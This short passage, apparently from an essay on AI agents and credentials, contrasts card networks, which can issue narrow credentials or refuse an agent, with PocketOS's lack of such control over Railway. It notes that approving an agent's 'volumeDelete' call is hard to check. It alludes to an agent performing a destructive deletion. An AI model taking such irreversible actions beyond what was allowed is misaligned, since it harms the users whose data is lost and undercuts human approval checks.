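Banks and card networks also control the system that accepts the credential, so they can create a narrower credential or refuse an agent. PocketOS had no such control over Railway. Purchases are also easier to check before approving. A shopper can check a shirt and its price in a few seconds, while a developer asked to approve `volumeDelete` would first have to find out what the volume held.
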